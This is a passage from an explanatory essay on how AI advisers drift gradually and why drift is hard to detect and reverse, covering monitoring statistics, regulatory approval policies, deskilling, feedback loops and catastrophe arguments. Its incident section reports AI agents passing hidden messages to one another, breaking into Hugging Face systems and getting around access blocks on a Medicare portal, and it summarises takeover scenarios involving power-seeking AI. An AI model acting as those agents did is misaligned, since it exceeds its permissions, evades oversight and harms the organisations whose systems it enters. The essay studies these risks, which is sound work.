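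The same problem affects tests of the software's users. If a hospital plants 50 errors a quarter, and the share that doctors accept rises from 40 per cent by three percentage points each quarter, each rise is about 0.3 standard errors. After twelve quarters, the total rise is nearly 4 standard errors. The change is in the doctors rather than the software, but the hospital again needs its first measurement to detect it.

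### False alarms

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If the software never changed, and each of twelve independent comparisons had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). For the software that loses half a point each time, the chance of at least one alarm is about 70 per cent. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and a manager who has already investigated two false alarms might reasonably ignore a third.

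A common remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so that each of the twelve has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 per cent. Comparisons with the previous release then detect the half-point loss only about one time in 100. The comparison between the twelfth release and the first version still detects the six-point loss about 91 per cent of the time.

Any error in a frozen baseline affects every later comparison. If the first version's true accuracy was 90 per cent but it scored 91.5 by luck, every later release will look 1.5 points worse by comparison than it should. A hospital can reduce this problem by measuring the baseline on many more cases than it uses for later tests. With 10,000 cases, the baseline's standard error falls to 0.3 points.

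### Adding up small shortfalls

A test that looks at each release separately throws away what earlier releases showed. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small shortfalls instead. Factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. After each test, the hospital calculates

new total = old total + shortfall − allowance

and resets the total to zero if it would be negative. The shortfall is how far the release scored below a fixed target, here 90 per cent. The allowance is a small amount that the hospital ignores each time, so that chance variation doesn't build up. When the total passes a set limit, the hospital investigates.

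With an allowance of half a point and a limit of four points, the declining software would, leaving chance aside, produce these totals:

| Release | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes at the fifth release, when the software is still right 87.5 per cent of the time. If accuracy stayed at 90 per cent, these settings would give a false alarm about once in 500 releases. The method is most useful for detecting a small loss that persists. If accuracy fell by one point and stayed there, the method would raise an alarm after about eight releases on average. Testing each release separately, with equally few false alarms, would take about 25.

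CUSUM works only if the target stays fixed. If the hospital resets the target each time to the accuracy of the last release it accepted, the shortfall is always half a point. The allowance cancels that shortfall, so the total stays at zero however bad the software becomes.

### Approving each version against the last

Better statistics don't help if the rules allow a small loss with every update. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting companies update medical AI under a procedure agreed in advance. Until then, it had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each update separately.

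Drug regulators already knew of a similar problem, which statisticians call bio-creep. A trial can show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the next trial can use that new drug as its standard. If this happens repeatedly, each drug may be slightly worse than the one before.

Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The simulated company had to demonstrate this with data, which is stricter than approving any update that hasn't been shown to be worse.

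Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the company alternated between the two. Every update looked like a reasonable trade-off, but each pair left the software 1.25 points worse on both. The researchers ran each approval policy 50 times, over 200 rounds of proposals:

| Policy | Average final sensitivity | Average final specificity |
|---|---|---|
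| Never update | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version let through about nine updates on average. Of 1,000 sick patients, the original software would have missed 212 and the final version 285. Testing on more patients wouldn't have prevented this, because each update really was within five points of the one before it.

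The company in this simulation proposed almost nothing but bad trades, which is unlikely in practice. But Feng and colleagues point out that a company could make its software worse with good intentions, for example by using fewer measurements to make it cheaper or easier to interpret.

A frozen baseline can also be too lenient if the software has improved since. In a second simulation, the proposed updates got better for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Software whose updates were compared only with the weak first version lost much of what it had gained and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9 per cent. Comparing updates with the last approved version gave 80.1 per cent, and comparing them with every approved version gave 79.9 per cent. A hospital should keep the first version as a permanent reference but also compare new releases with the best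 version it has had.

Comparing each proposed update with every approved version can delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity under this policy averaged 75.3 per cent over the whole run, compared with 77.1 per cent when proposals were compared only with the last version. The stricter policy is probably still worth using for software that sorts emergency patients, because a hidden decline could lead to deaths.

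China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, has a rule that partly avoids the problem. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, an update based on new training data counts as major if performance differs significantly from the last registration. The manufacturer must submit a major update for review but can manage a minor one itself. Minor updates don't create a new registration, so each comparison with the registered version should include the effects of all the minor updates made since.

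But "significantly" here means statistically significantly, so using fewer test cases makes an update more likely to count as minor. With 200 cases, the one-sided test described earlier would detect a six-point loss only slightly more than half the time. A rule like this needs a minimum number of test cases, because otherwise companies benefit from testing less.

### Do people overlook gradual misconduct?

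People who supervise an adviser might also judge each step by comparing it with the previous one. The best-known experiment on this is now hard to rely on. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount inside. Participants could either reject an estimate or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount.

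For half the participants, the estimates stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw identical estimates for the last six rounds. People approved these inflated estimates 52 per cent of the time after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump.

Participants earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved, with a 10 per cent chance of a check that would cost them $5 if the estimate was too far out. Approving $14 therefore earned 56 cents and risked an average loss of 50 cents, so some participants may have approved estimates they knew were wrong. The researchers ran a second study to see whether the gradual rise had changed what people believed, in which 74 people finished by estimating the amount themselves. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on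 average, compared with $10.23 for the others, so their judgement seemed to have shifted, but nowhere near as far as $14.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In a February 2025 statement on the website Many Co-Authors, he says that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the original results of one of its studies. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. *THE FRAUDULENT SCIENCE OF SUCCESS* (2025) reports that an internal Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies any wrongdoing.

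*The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another experiment, in which people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. The experiment tested people's own conduct, so it provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice the same pattern in someone else or in software. It is plausible that people overlook gradual misconduct in others, but the claim currently lacks good experimental support.

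### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA provides more detailed evidence, although from a single organisation. In January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had been finding problems with the seals since the late 1970s. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA kept deciding to fly, and her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, popularised the term "normalisation of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes this as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation.

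In Vaughan's account, NASA repeatedly went through the same cycle. Engineers found a sign of danger, NASA formally acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, so over several years NASA came to treat as normal a level of damage it would have rejected at the start. This is the same mistake as comparing each software release with the last, except that NASA's rules were changing.

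NASA followed every prescribed procedure as this happened, according to Astronomy magazine, which quotes Vaughan as saying that the repairs continued until "accepting the failure was normal and routine for them". The shuttle's safe returns also made the repairs seem to be working, although even with a flaw that destroys one flight in 50, for example, there is a 62 per cent chance that 24 flights in a row will return safely.

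The damage was also hard to recognise as a warning because so much else went wrong. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* explains that the shuttle was really an experimental vehicle and had anomalies on many parts on every mission. The O-ring damage and the foam debris involved in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 both stood out less at the time than they did afterwards.

Engineers warned about the cold weather forecast for Challenger's launch, but according to Columbia Magazine, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. An AI supplier sets a similar standard if it releases every update that nobody has proved to be worse. When a decline is slow, the people who want to stop it will usually have too little evidence at any given moment to meet that standard.

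A hospital could normalise deviance in the same way. Its protocol might require a doctor to read the chart before signing the urgency category assigned by the software. On one busy night, doctors sign 20 without reading the charts, and no patient comes to harm. The next busy night, 40 seems acceptable, and a year later a manager might set staffing levels assuming that doctors don't read charts for the less urgent categories.

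Vaughan's account explains a disaster after it happened, so it can't show how often organisations accept small departures from their rules without harm. Some departures may even improve on a rule that was too strict. To tell harmful departures from harmless ones, an organisation needs to know what its original rule was for, as well as what it accepted last time.

### Sudden events can go unnoticed too

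A sudden failure is often easier to detect because it is large compared with normal variation, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It may also interrupt something that people are using. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

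*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a presentation by OpenAI to reconstruct the two months of events that led to the attack. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and on 26 May they gained indirect internet access. On 4 July, their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage, after which OpenAI deleted the messages and revoked the compromised credentials. The outage drew attention to behaviour that had been developing for weeks while the store kept working.

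OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI had not yet made the connection in its own investigation, so the speed of the disclosure depended heavily on Hugging Face noticing the attack.

An equally abrupt event in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

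ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI discovered the activity in August, while looking for misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI notified the authorities on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, and said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts". The agency that runs the portal reported the breach to Australia's cybersecurity centre five days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

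The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that an inquiry will examine why the government's own systems missed it. An intrusion that only copies some statistics may not disrupt anything, so users of the portal had no reason to complain.

Both incidents involved agents rather than advisers, but an adviser can also change abruptly without anyone noticing. Shao and colleagues' system suddenly became less safe after one well-rated refund. Customers of a system like that would be unlikely to report a problem, because they would be getting refunds.

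An abrupt event is easier to date once someone looks for it. Investigators could date the Medicare breach to a single day even though they began months later, which is rarely possible with a gradual decline.

### Doesn't slow change leave more time to notice?

Slow decline is safer than sudden failure in one respect, because people have more chances to notice it and more time to act before it becomes severe. If an adviser suddenly started sending heart attack patients home, several might die before anyone could respond. A decline spread over three years would leave time for dozens of tests, and an organisation that used them well could stop it early.

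Slow change gives an organisation more time to notice a problem, but the extra time helps only if the organisation compares its results with a fixed standard. A supplier that compares each release with the last has about a 10 per cent chance of catching each half-point loss. If the losses were smaller, that chance would be closer to the 5 per cent rate of false alarms, and more tests of this kind would mostly produce more false alarms.

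Even with a frozen baseline, a slower decline can do more harm before it is detected. With 1,000 test cases, a single comparison has an even chance of catching a loss of about 2.3 points, however long the loss took to build up. Suppose the triage software handles 1,000 patients a month and gets a new release every month. If it loses half a point per release, the loss reaches 2.3 points in about five months, after roughly 75 extra wrong recommendations. If it loses a tenth of a point per release, that takes about 23 months, with roughly 276 extra wrong recommendations. Adding up the evidence from all the tests, as CUSUM does, would reduce this delay.

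The standard can also become outdated as patients and treatment guidelines change. Feng and colleagues found that even their strict policy failed when the relative performance of versions kept changing. It approved versions that looked better only at the time of the test, and its average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for leaving the first version in place.

The people who remember how the adviser used to work may also leave during that time. A doctor who joins in the third year has only seen colleagues sign categories without reading the charts, and has no reason to find this odd. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between. Such a review would be most useful if the reviewers worked from the original test results and protocol, because the staff's sense of what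 is normal may have drifted too.

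## Why is gradual change hard to reverse?

Gradual change is hard to reverse because reverting an AI adviser to an earlier version restores only the software. By then, its users may have lost skills, its advice may have altered the records that a hospital, for example, would use to judge or retrain it, and people have acted on its recommendations. An organisation that notices the change late has often built more of its work around the adviser, which makes removing it more expensive.

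### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An AI adviser marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well doctors at four Polish centres worked without the AI before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021.

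The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

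But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres more room for other patients. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might be responsible.

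The patients examined after the centres introduced the AI were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The detection rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

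*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

### Does the skill come back?

Doctors who only pay less attention because they are used to having help might become attentive again once the AI is gone, but if they have lost the ability itself, switching the AI off leaves patients with less capable doctors.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors perform after AI assistance is removed. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

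| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

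The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues, in Poland, tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues, in Norway, tested doctors who no longer had it. The Norwegian team therefore suggests that any loss of skill might be temporary.

However, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The doctors had also used the AI for months rather than years, and had kept doing the whole examination themselves.

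Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although ordinary practice during that time could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

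A loss of skill can also make an adviser look more useful than it is. After doctors in Poland started using the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without it. A manager comparing only these rates would conclude that removing the AI would lower detection by 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points below the rate before anyone had used it. That gap could be due to chance, but a hospital without the earlier measurement wouldn't know it existed.

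### How a good warning erases its own evidence

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that early treatment can sometimes prevent. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same fast pulse and low blood pressure, and 60 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. An AI adviser estimates their risk at 60 per cent, so doctors treat all 100. The treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases, so 15 patients develop sepsis.

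The records now show 100 warnings and 15 cases, so most of the warnings look like false alarms. If the supplier retrains the adviser on these records, the new version will estimate such patients' risk at 15 per cent. If the hospital alerts doctors only when the estimated risk is above 20 per cent, the warnings stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 60 in every 100 develop sepsis. The next retraining brings the warnings back, and the cycle repeats.

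Here the data have changed because the advice worked. The hospital could reinstall the first version, but if it tested both versions on records from when the first was in use, the better one would look worse.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, set out a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. It treats retraining as a repeated step:

next model = the model that best fits the data produced under the current model

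A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces leaves it unchanged. The paper shows that retraining can reach such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The sepsis alert does not meet this condition, because a small change that moves the predicted risk across the 20 per cent line changes the number of cases from 15 to 60.

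Now suppose doctors respond more gradually, treating 60 per cent of patients when the adviser gives a risk of 60 per cent, 40 per cent when it gives 40, and so on. Each new version then learns

next risk = 0.6 × (1 − 0.75 × current risk)

As the adviser is retrained, its predicted risk of sepsis goes from 60 per cent to 33, 45, 40 and 42, and settles at about 41. That prediction is accurate, since 41 in 100 patients then develop sepsis. But only 33 did under the first version, because its higher prediction led doctors to treat more people. Retraining has therefore made the adviser accurate but left eight more patients in every 100 with sepsis.

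Hardt (2026) is more optimistic. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that retraining, with suitable limits on how the model can change, converges on the direction of a "stable signal", a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, however strongly the model influences the rest. In the sepsis example, the stable signal might be how serious the infection is. But the signal's direction is roughly the relative importance of each symptom, so an adviser might rank patients sensibly and still misjudge how high their risk is.

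### What simulations and real records show

An early simulation for hospitals came from Akhil Vaid and colleagues in October 2023. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they tested three situations:

- When they put a model that predicts deaths into use and retrained it once, it lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms.
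- When they created a death-prediction model after a model for acute kidney injury had already been in use, the new model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity.
- When they introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent.

The last two results mean that a hospital could keep one adviser unchanged and still spoil the data for another. These results come from simulations, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

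When Scotland's health service replaced version 3 of SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, it had to consider how doctors' use of the old score might have affected the data for training the new one. Family doctors had been able to see version 3 since about 2012. If they had given extra care to people with high scores and kept them out of hospital, the training data for version 4 would make those people look safer than they were. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* suggests showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy. This would protect patients, but the old version would have to keep running alongside its replacement.

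A tool that warns of sepsis can also depend on the doctors it advises. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a study by Kamran and others of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool. When the researchers compared patients with sepsis to patients without it, the tool gave the patient with sepsis the higher score in 87% of comparisons across all its predictions. That fell to 47% for predictions made before doctors had ordered a first relevant test or treatment, which is no better than guessing (50%). This suggests that the tool was partly picking up the doctors' own suspicions. If doctors started waiting for the tool before ordering tests, it would lose that information, and going back to an older version of the software would not restore it.

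Hospitals could avoid these problems by withholding the advice for some randomly chosen patients, but this may be unethical once doctors rely on it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating what would have happened without the advice. In the sepsis example, if the hospital knows that treatment prevents three-quarters of cases, it can calculate that the 15 cases among treated patients would have been 60 without treatment. The method worked well in simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works and a record of who received it.

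Refusing to retrain a model isn't a general solution either. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations of the Covid-19 pandemic in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones. It also describes a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full historical data worked better than repeated updates on recent data alone. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep its records from before it started using the AI adviser.

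### Decisions already taken

Restoring better software improves later decisions but doesn't change earlier ones, just as caps and resets in Oberman's model don't undo past steering. Suppose the triage software sorted 12,000 patients over a year in which it was six percentage points less accurate than its first version. It put about 720 more patients in the wrong category than the first version would have, and nobody has a list of them.

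If the hospital stored each patient's details, it could run both versions on the old cases and review only those where they disagree. If the versions disagreed on 8 per cent, doctors would read 960 charts instead of 12,000. They might find people who still need a scan or a follow-up appointment. The hospital can apologise and pay compensation to a patient who waited too long with a heart attack, but it can't undo the damage.

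Court rulings can also come too late to reverse a change. A federal court found that the cancellation of humanities grants, which was based on ChatGPT's answers, was unconstitutional, but by the time of such a ruling, a project may already have lost its staff. The longer a change goes unnoticed, the more decisions people base on earlier ones, and the fewer they can reopen.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

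Users can make a system harder to withdraw even when its developer has a replacement ready. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that people lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5.

Many users protested. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat reported.

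In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around its answers. The posts came from only 381 accounts that used the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how common dependence and attachment were among ChatGPT's users.

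One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. This would be a worrying result of training on approval, because the most attached users would also be the most determined to keep the system. But protesters also had ordinary complaints. They were paying for a product that changed overnight, and some thought the replacement was worse. Lai found that the loss of choice was itself an important reason for the protest.

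On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users objected again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time the company went ahead. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered more control over their tone and warmth. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Even so, 0.1 per cent of the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

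OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o failed because users objected. The second succeeded six months later, after most people had moved to something else. OpenAI never lost the ability to withdraw the model, so this wasn't a loss of control.

The episode also shows that an old version may no longer be available to restore. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the continually updated version of GPT-4o from its developer service on 17 February 2026. The latest fixed copy still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes users had experienced.

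### Why leaving costs more each year

Each new use of an AI adviser adds something the organisation must replace if it withdraws the system. The uses also come to depend on each other. If a hospital withdraws triage software that both sorts patients and assigns beds, it must find another way to do each job and to connect them.

Suppose each use saves the hospital 1,000 staff hours a year. Replacing a use would take 500 hours, and rebuilding the connection between any two uses would take another 400.

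| Uses of the software | Hours saved per year | One-off hours needed to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 6,500 |

Managers see that each extension they approve saves the same 1,000 hours a year. The first use added 500 hours to the work of leaving the system and the fifth added 2,100, but managers probably don't notice this increase because nobody has to do the work until the hospital tries to leave.

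Now suppose the software develops a fault that will cause 3,000 hours of extra work before the supplier can fix it. If the hospital uses the software for two tasks, withdrawing it would take only 1,400 hours of work, leaving aside the savings the hospital would lose. With five uses, withdrawing it would take more work than putting up with the fault, so the hospital no longer has a good way to respond. A supplier that knows this may be slower to fix the fault.

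The fifth use could still have been a good decision. If there is a one in ten chance each year that the hospital will need to withdraw the software, the extra 2,100 hours amount to an expected 210 hours a year, compared with a saving of 1,000. But this calculation counts only the hospital's hours. If the fault harms patients, the hospital may keep the software to avoid the work of withdrawing it, and much of the resulting harm would fall on patients.

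Lost skills and altered data also make gradual change harder to reverse. A hospital that hasn't replaced its experienced triage nurses would need to recruit and train new ones. If its records contain mostly categories the software proposed, it also has little independent evidence for training another system. Personalised advisers raise a similar problem for individual users. Wu cites research by Engels suggesting that people can become locked into a platform if they can't take their data with them, which leaves them with less bargaining power when the service changes.

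### Advisers that people withdrew quickly

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days because it still had the previous version and few people had had time to build anything around the new one. The reversal also left users with a nearly identical product. Withdrawing GPT-4o itself in August was harder because people had been using it for more than a year.

In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, doctors gave up their AI adviser without any measurable loss. The researchers had planned its removal from the start and had measured the doctors' performance beforehand, so they could check whether it had suffered. The clinics could also complete examinations without the AI. Experienced doctors had little to lose by giving it up, since it hadn't improved their detection rate.

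Withdrawal was easier for OpenAI and the Norwegian clinics because people could carry on working in a familiar way. OpenAI was replacing one chatbot version with another, and the clinics were ending a trial. But a hospital that had used an AI adviser for ten years and cut its staff accordingly would find it much harder to stop, even if it had kept every old version of the software.

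## Could gradual drift become a catastrophe?

Gradual drift could become a catastrophe if many institutions came to depend on AI advisers at the same time and nobody outside those institutions could correct the advisers' mistakes. If one hospital can't do without its faulty triage software, ambulances can still take patients elsewhere and a regulator can step in. A whole society would be in danger only if those outside checks failed too.

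### From many small losses to a large one

The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. AI advisers strongly influence decisions in institutions whose mistakes can kill many people, such as armed forces, health services and governments.
2. A few AI models serve many of these institutions, so their errors coincide.
3. The bodies that should correct the errors, such as courts, auditors and regulators, use the same advisers.
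4. Competition punishes any institution that stops using its adviser.

No single work makes the argument in quite this form, but three accounts of slow failure each supply part of it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, described two kinds of failure in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, and this crowds out what they actually want. A police force can measure complaints more easily than safety, so its systems might learn to suppress complaints and hide failures. As such systems improve by trial and error, people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. A shock such as a war then sets off a cascade of failures. The other two accounts don't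 depend on AI systems seeking power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. A state that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to listen to voters. However, the argument is mainly about AI replacing people. AI advisers weaken this kind of leverage less than full automation would, because a doctor who signs whatever the triage software proposes still has a job and can still go on strike.

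*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) focuses on how separate harms combine. It contrasts the usual "decisive" view, in which an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" view, in which smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In the accumulative view, a disturbance spreads between connected systems, feedback amplifies it, and beyond some threshold the whole network changes abruptly.

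Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. People can no longer tell fabricated evidence from real documents, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh argues that harms like these, which people usually treat as separate from existential risk, could cause an existential catastrophe. But much of the damage in the scenario comes from criminals, propagandists and governments misusing AI, so drifting advisers would be only one contributor. Kasirzadeh also doesn't try to locate the threshold for catastrophe, which makes it hard to test whether society is approaching it.

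### Advice in the armed forces

AI advisers have reached institutions that can do great harm. In September 2026, a US defence official said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the defence department's AI platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Before the platform existed, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI. Many of the new users may be drafting routine documents, so the figure is weak evidence of how far military decisions depend on AI.

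In a more worrying incident that spring, the US nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed it was carrying components for nuclear weapons, according to a defence department account cited in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at a think tank, said public reports suggested that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the intelligence report. If so, the chatbot had only an advisory role. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that the technology world is too busy with "imaginary doomsday scenarios" to pay attention to a real one.

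The incident shows that bad advice can bring two nuclear powers close to a confrontation. But it involved only one bad report, and to attribute it to drift, investigators would need to show that analysts had checked such reports less and less carefully over time.

### One model, many hospitals

Shared models can turn scattered mistakes into simultaneous ones. Suppose a new disease reaches 100 hospitals, and each hospital's triage software has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it. If the hospitals use unrelated software, about five will get it wrong, and the other 95 can warn them. The chance that 20 or more get it wrong is about one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all get it wrong at once. The average number of failures is five in both cases, but the shared model makes widespread failure far more likely.

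Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Models from different suppliers may still share some errors, because developers often train on the same data. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive used in much of the world's AI training. The audit found that English-language content from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 items to roughly 40,000 in a year. Rival models trained on the archive could learn the same false claims.

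However, models given the same flawed data won't necessarily make the same mistakes. The same biased histories led some newer models to give mostly unsafe advice but had no such effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When the reviewer asks the same adviser

A second opinion is worth much less if it comes from a similar source. Suppose an agency's adviser is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and an auditor checks each case with a second adviser that has the same error rate. The chance that both are wrong is

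p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the error rate, here 0.05, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated advisers to 1 for identical ones. If their errors are unrelated, only two or three mistakes get past the auditor. With a correlation of 0.5, about 26 do, and with identical advisers all 50 do.

There is some evidence that governments struggle to check AI independently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security specialists, and many complained that the US government lacks the expertise to test suppliers' claims. One described "no independent capacity for evaluation". That is a serious weakness, but relying on a supplier's claims is different from using the supplier's model to check them.

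This is currently the weakest part of the argument, because many of the bodies that correct AI-assisted decisions still seem to work independently. A federal court ruled against the grant cancellations that were based on ChatGPT's answers, and Eticas audited Spain's risk score from outside. Reviewers can also use AI without deferring to it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to find themes in their respondents' written answers, but team members then read the full text to check the results.

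### When withdrawing helps a rival

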